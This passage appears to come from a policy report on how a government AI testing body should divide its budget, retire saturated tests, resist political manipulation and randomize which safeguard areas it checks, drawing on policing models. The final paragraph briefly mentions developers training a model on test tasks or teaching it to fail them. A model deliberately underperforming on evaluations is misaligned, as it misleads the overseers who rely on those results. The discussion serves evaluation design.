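- Stop using a test on leading models when several of them score near the maximum and their scores are too close to separate. Keep it for weaker and open-weight models.
- Repair or drop a test if an audit finds that more than a set share of its tasks are faulty or have leaked.
- Drop a test if no plausible result would change a decision.
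- Keep a few tests that every model fails, since the first success would be a warning.

The last rule is an exception to the saturation index, which is at its maximum when every model scores zero.

### Reviewing the split during the year

The evaluator should review its budget every three months, and sooner if a model crosses a dangerous threshold, a major safeguard fails or a partner withdraws. Section 3 estimated that open-weight models are likely to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in early 2027. If they do, testing Astra's safeguards will matter less and warning defenders will matter more.

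At each review, the evaluator should count only the money still to be spent and the value still to be gained. Suppose it has spent $3m of the $4m for an uplift study, and a newer model has cut the study's expected value from $20m to $12m. The study would have been a poor choice at the start of the year if it had offered only $12m of value for $4m. But finishing it now costs $1m and gains $12m, so the evaluator should finish. If the remaining value were $0.5m, the evaluator should stop, however much it had already spent.

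Moving people between programs takes time, so a small improvement isn't worth a reorganization. If reallocating staff based on new estimates would raise the total from $51m to $52m, the evaluator should usually wait until the next annual plan.

### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

The best objection to this exercise is that the true uncertainty is much larger than the ranges above. In Section 3's example, the expected loss from a pandemic could be anywhere in a thousandfold range. If biological harm is ten times as likely as the evaluator assumed, red-teaming is worth $110m and the uplift study $200m. The best set would then include both, whereas it would include neither if the harm were a tenth as likely as assumed.

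But the chance of a pandemic barely affects the comparison between those two programs. Red-teaming returns 10% more per dollar than the uplift study in both cases, because both returns depend on the same uncertain figure. So calculations are most useful for choosing tests within a domain. When dividing money between domains, officials can use them to see which assumptions matter and to rule out options that are bad under all of them, but they still have to make a judgment. The domain minimums limit the damage if that judgment is wrong.

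An evaluator that won't write down any numbers still has to divide its budget, and others will find its assumptions harder to check.

### Who might change the numbers?

When a $2m change in one estimate can redirect more than $4m of spending, the budget is easy to manipulate. Program managers can exaggerate the value of their own work, and political leaders can ask for less spending on tests that might embarrass a favored company.

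The US center shows why this is a practical concern. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. According to ABC News, Congress started asking in August why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely some AI systems performed.

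Elected officials are entitled to decide how much weight to give different harms, but they shouldn't decide how often a test misses a dangerous model. An evaluator can have them set the minimum for each domain, while technical staff who don't run the programs estimate accuracy and cost. It should record the estimates before it knows which company's model is next, and log who changed each one and why. It could also publish its spending by domain without revealing any test.

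A determined government could still override all of this. The records would at least let a legislature or an auditor see what had changed.

### Will developers prepare for the tests?

If a developer knows the evaluator's plan, it may fix only what the evaluator will test. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, analyzed a similar problem with speeding drivers. If there are few police and their locations are secret, the risk of a fine is so low that everyone speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations slows drivers on those roads. With many police or high fines, secrecy works better because drivers slow down everywhere.

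The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose a developer might have weak safeguards in any of 20 areas, and the evaluator can test four. Strengthening the safeguards in one area costs the developer $1m. If the evaluator finds weak safeguards there, repairs and bad publicity cost the developer $3m.

| What the evaluator announces | Expected penalty for each weak area | Areas the developer strengthens |
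|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tests 4 of the 20 at random | $0.6m | 0 |
| The 4 areas it will test | $3m in those areas | 4 |
| A list of 11, from which it will test 4 at random | $1.09m in listed areas | 11 |

The third approach works best because it makes the list as long as possible while keeping the expected penalty above $1m. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar on a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced extra checks for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one highway. If being caught cost the developer $10m, the evaluator could keep its plans secret and the developer would still strengthen all 20 areas.

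The evaluator can also change the list from time to time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and they found support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

Preparing for a test is welcome when it strengthens the developer's safeguards, but it ruins a test of ability if the developer trains the model on the tasks or teaches it to fail them. The evaluator should therefore announce the areas it may test and the standard it expects, but keep the tasks private. If a government keeps bad results secret and can't require repairs, the penalty for a bad result may be lower than the $1m cost of strengthening an area, and then no testing schedule will persuade the developer to spend the money.
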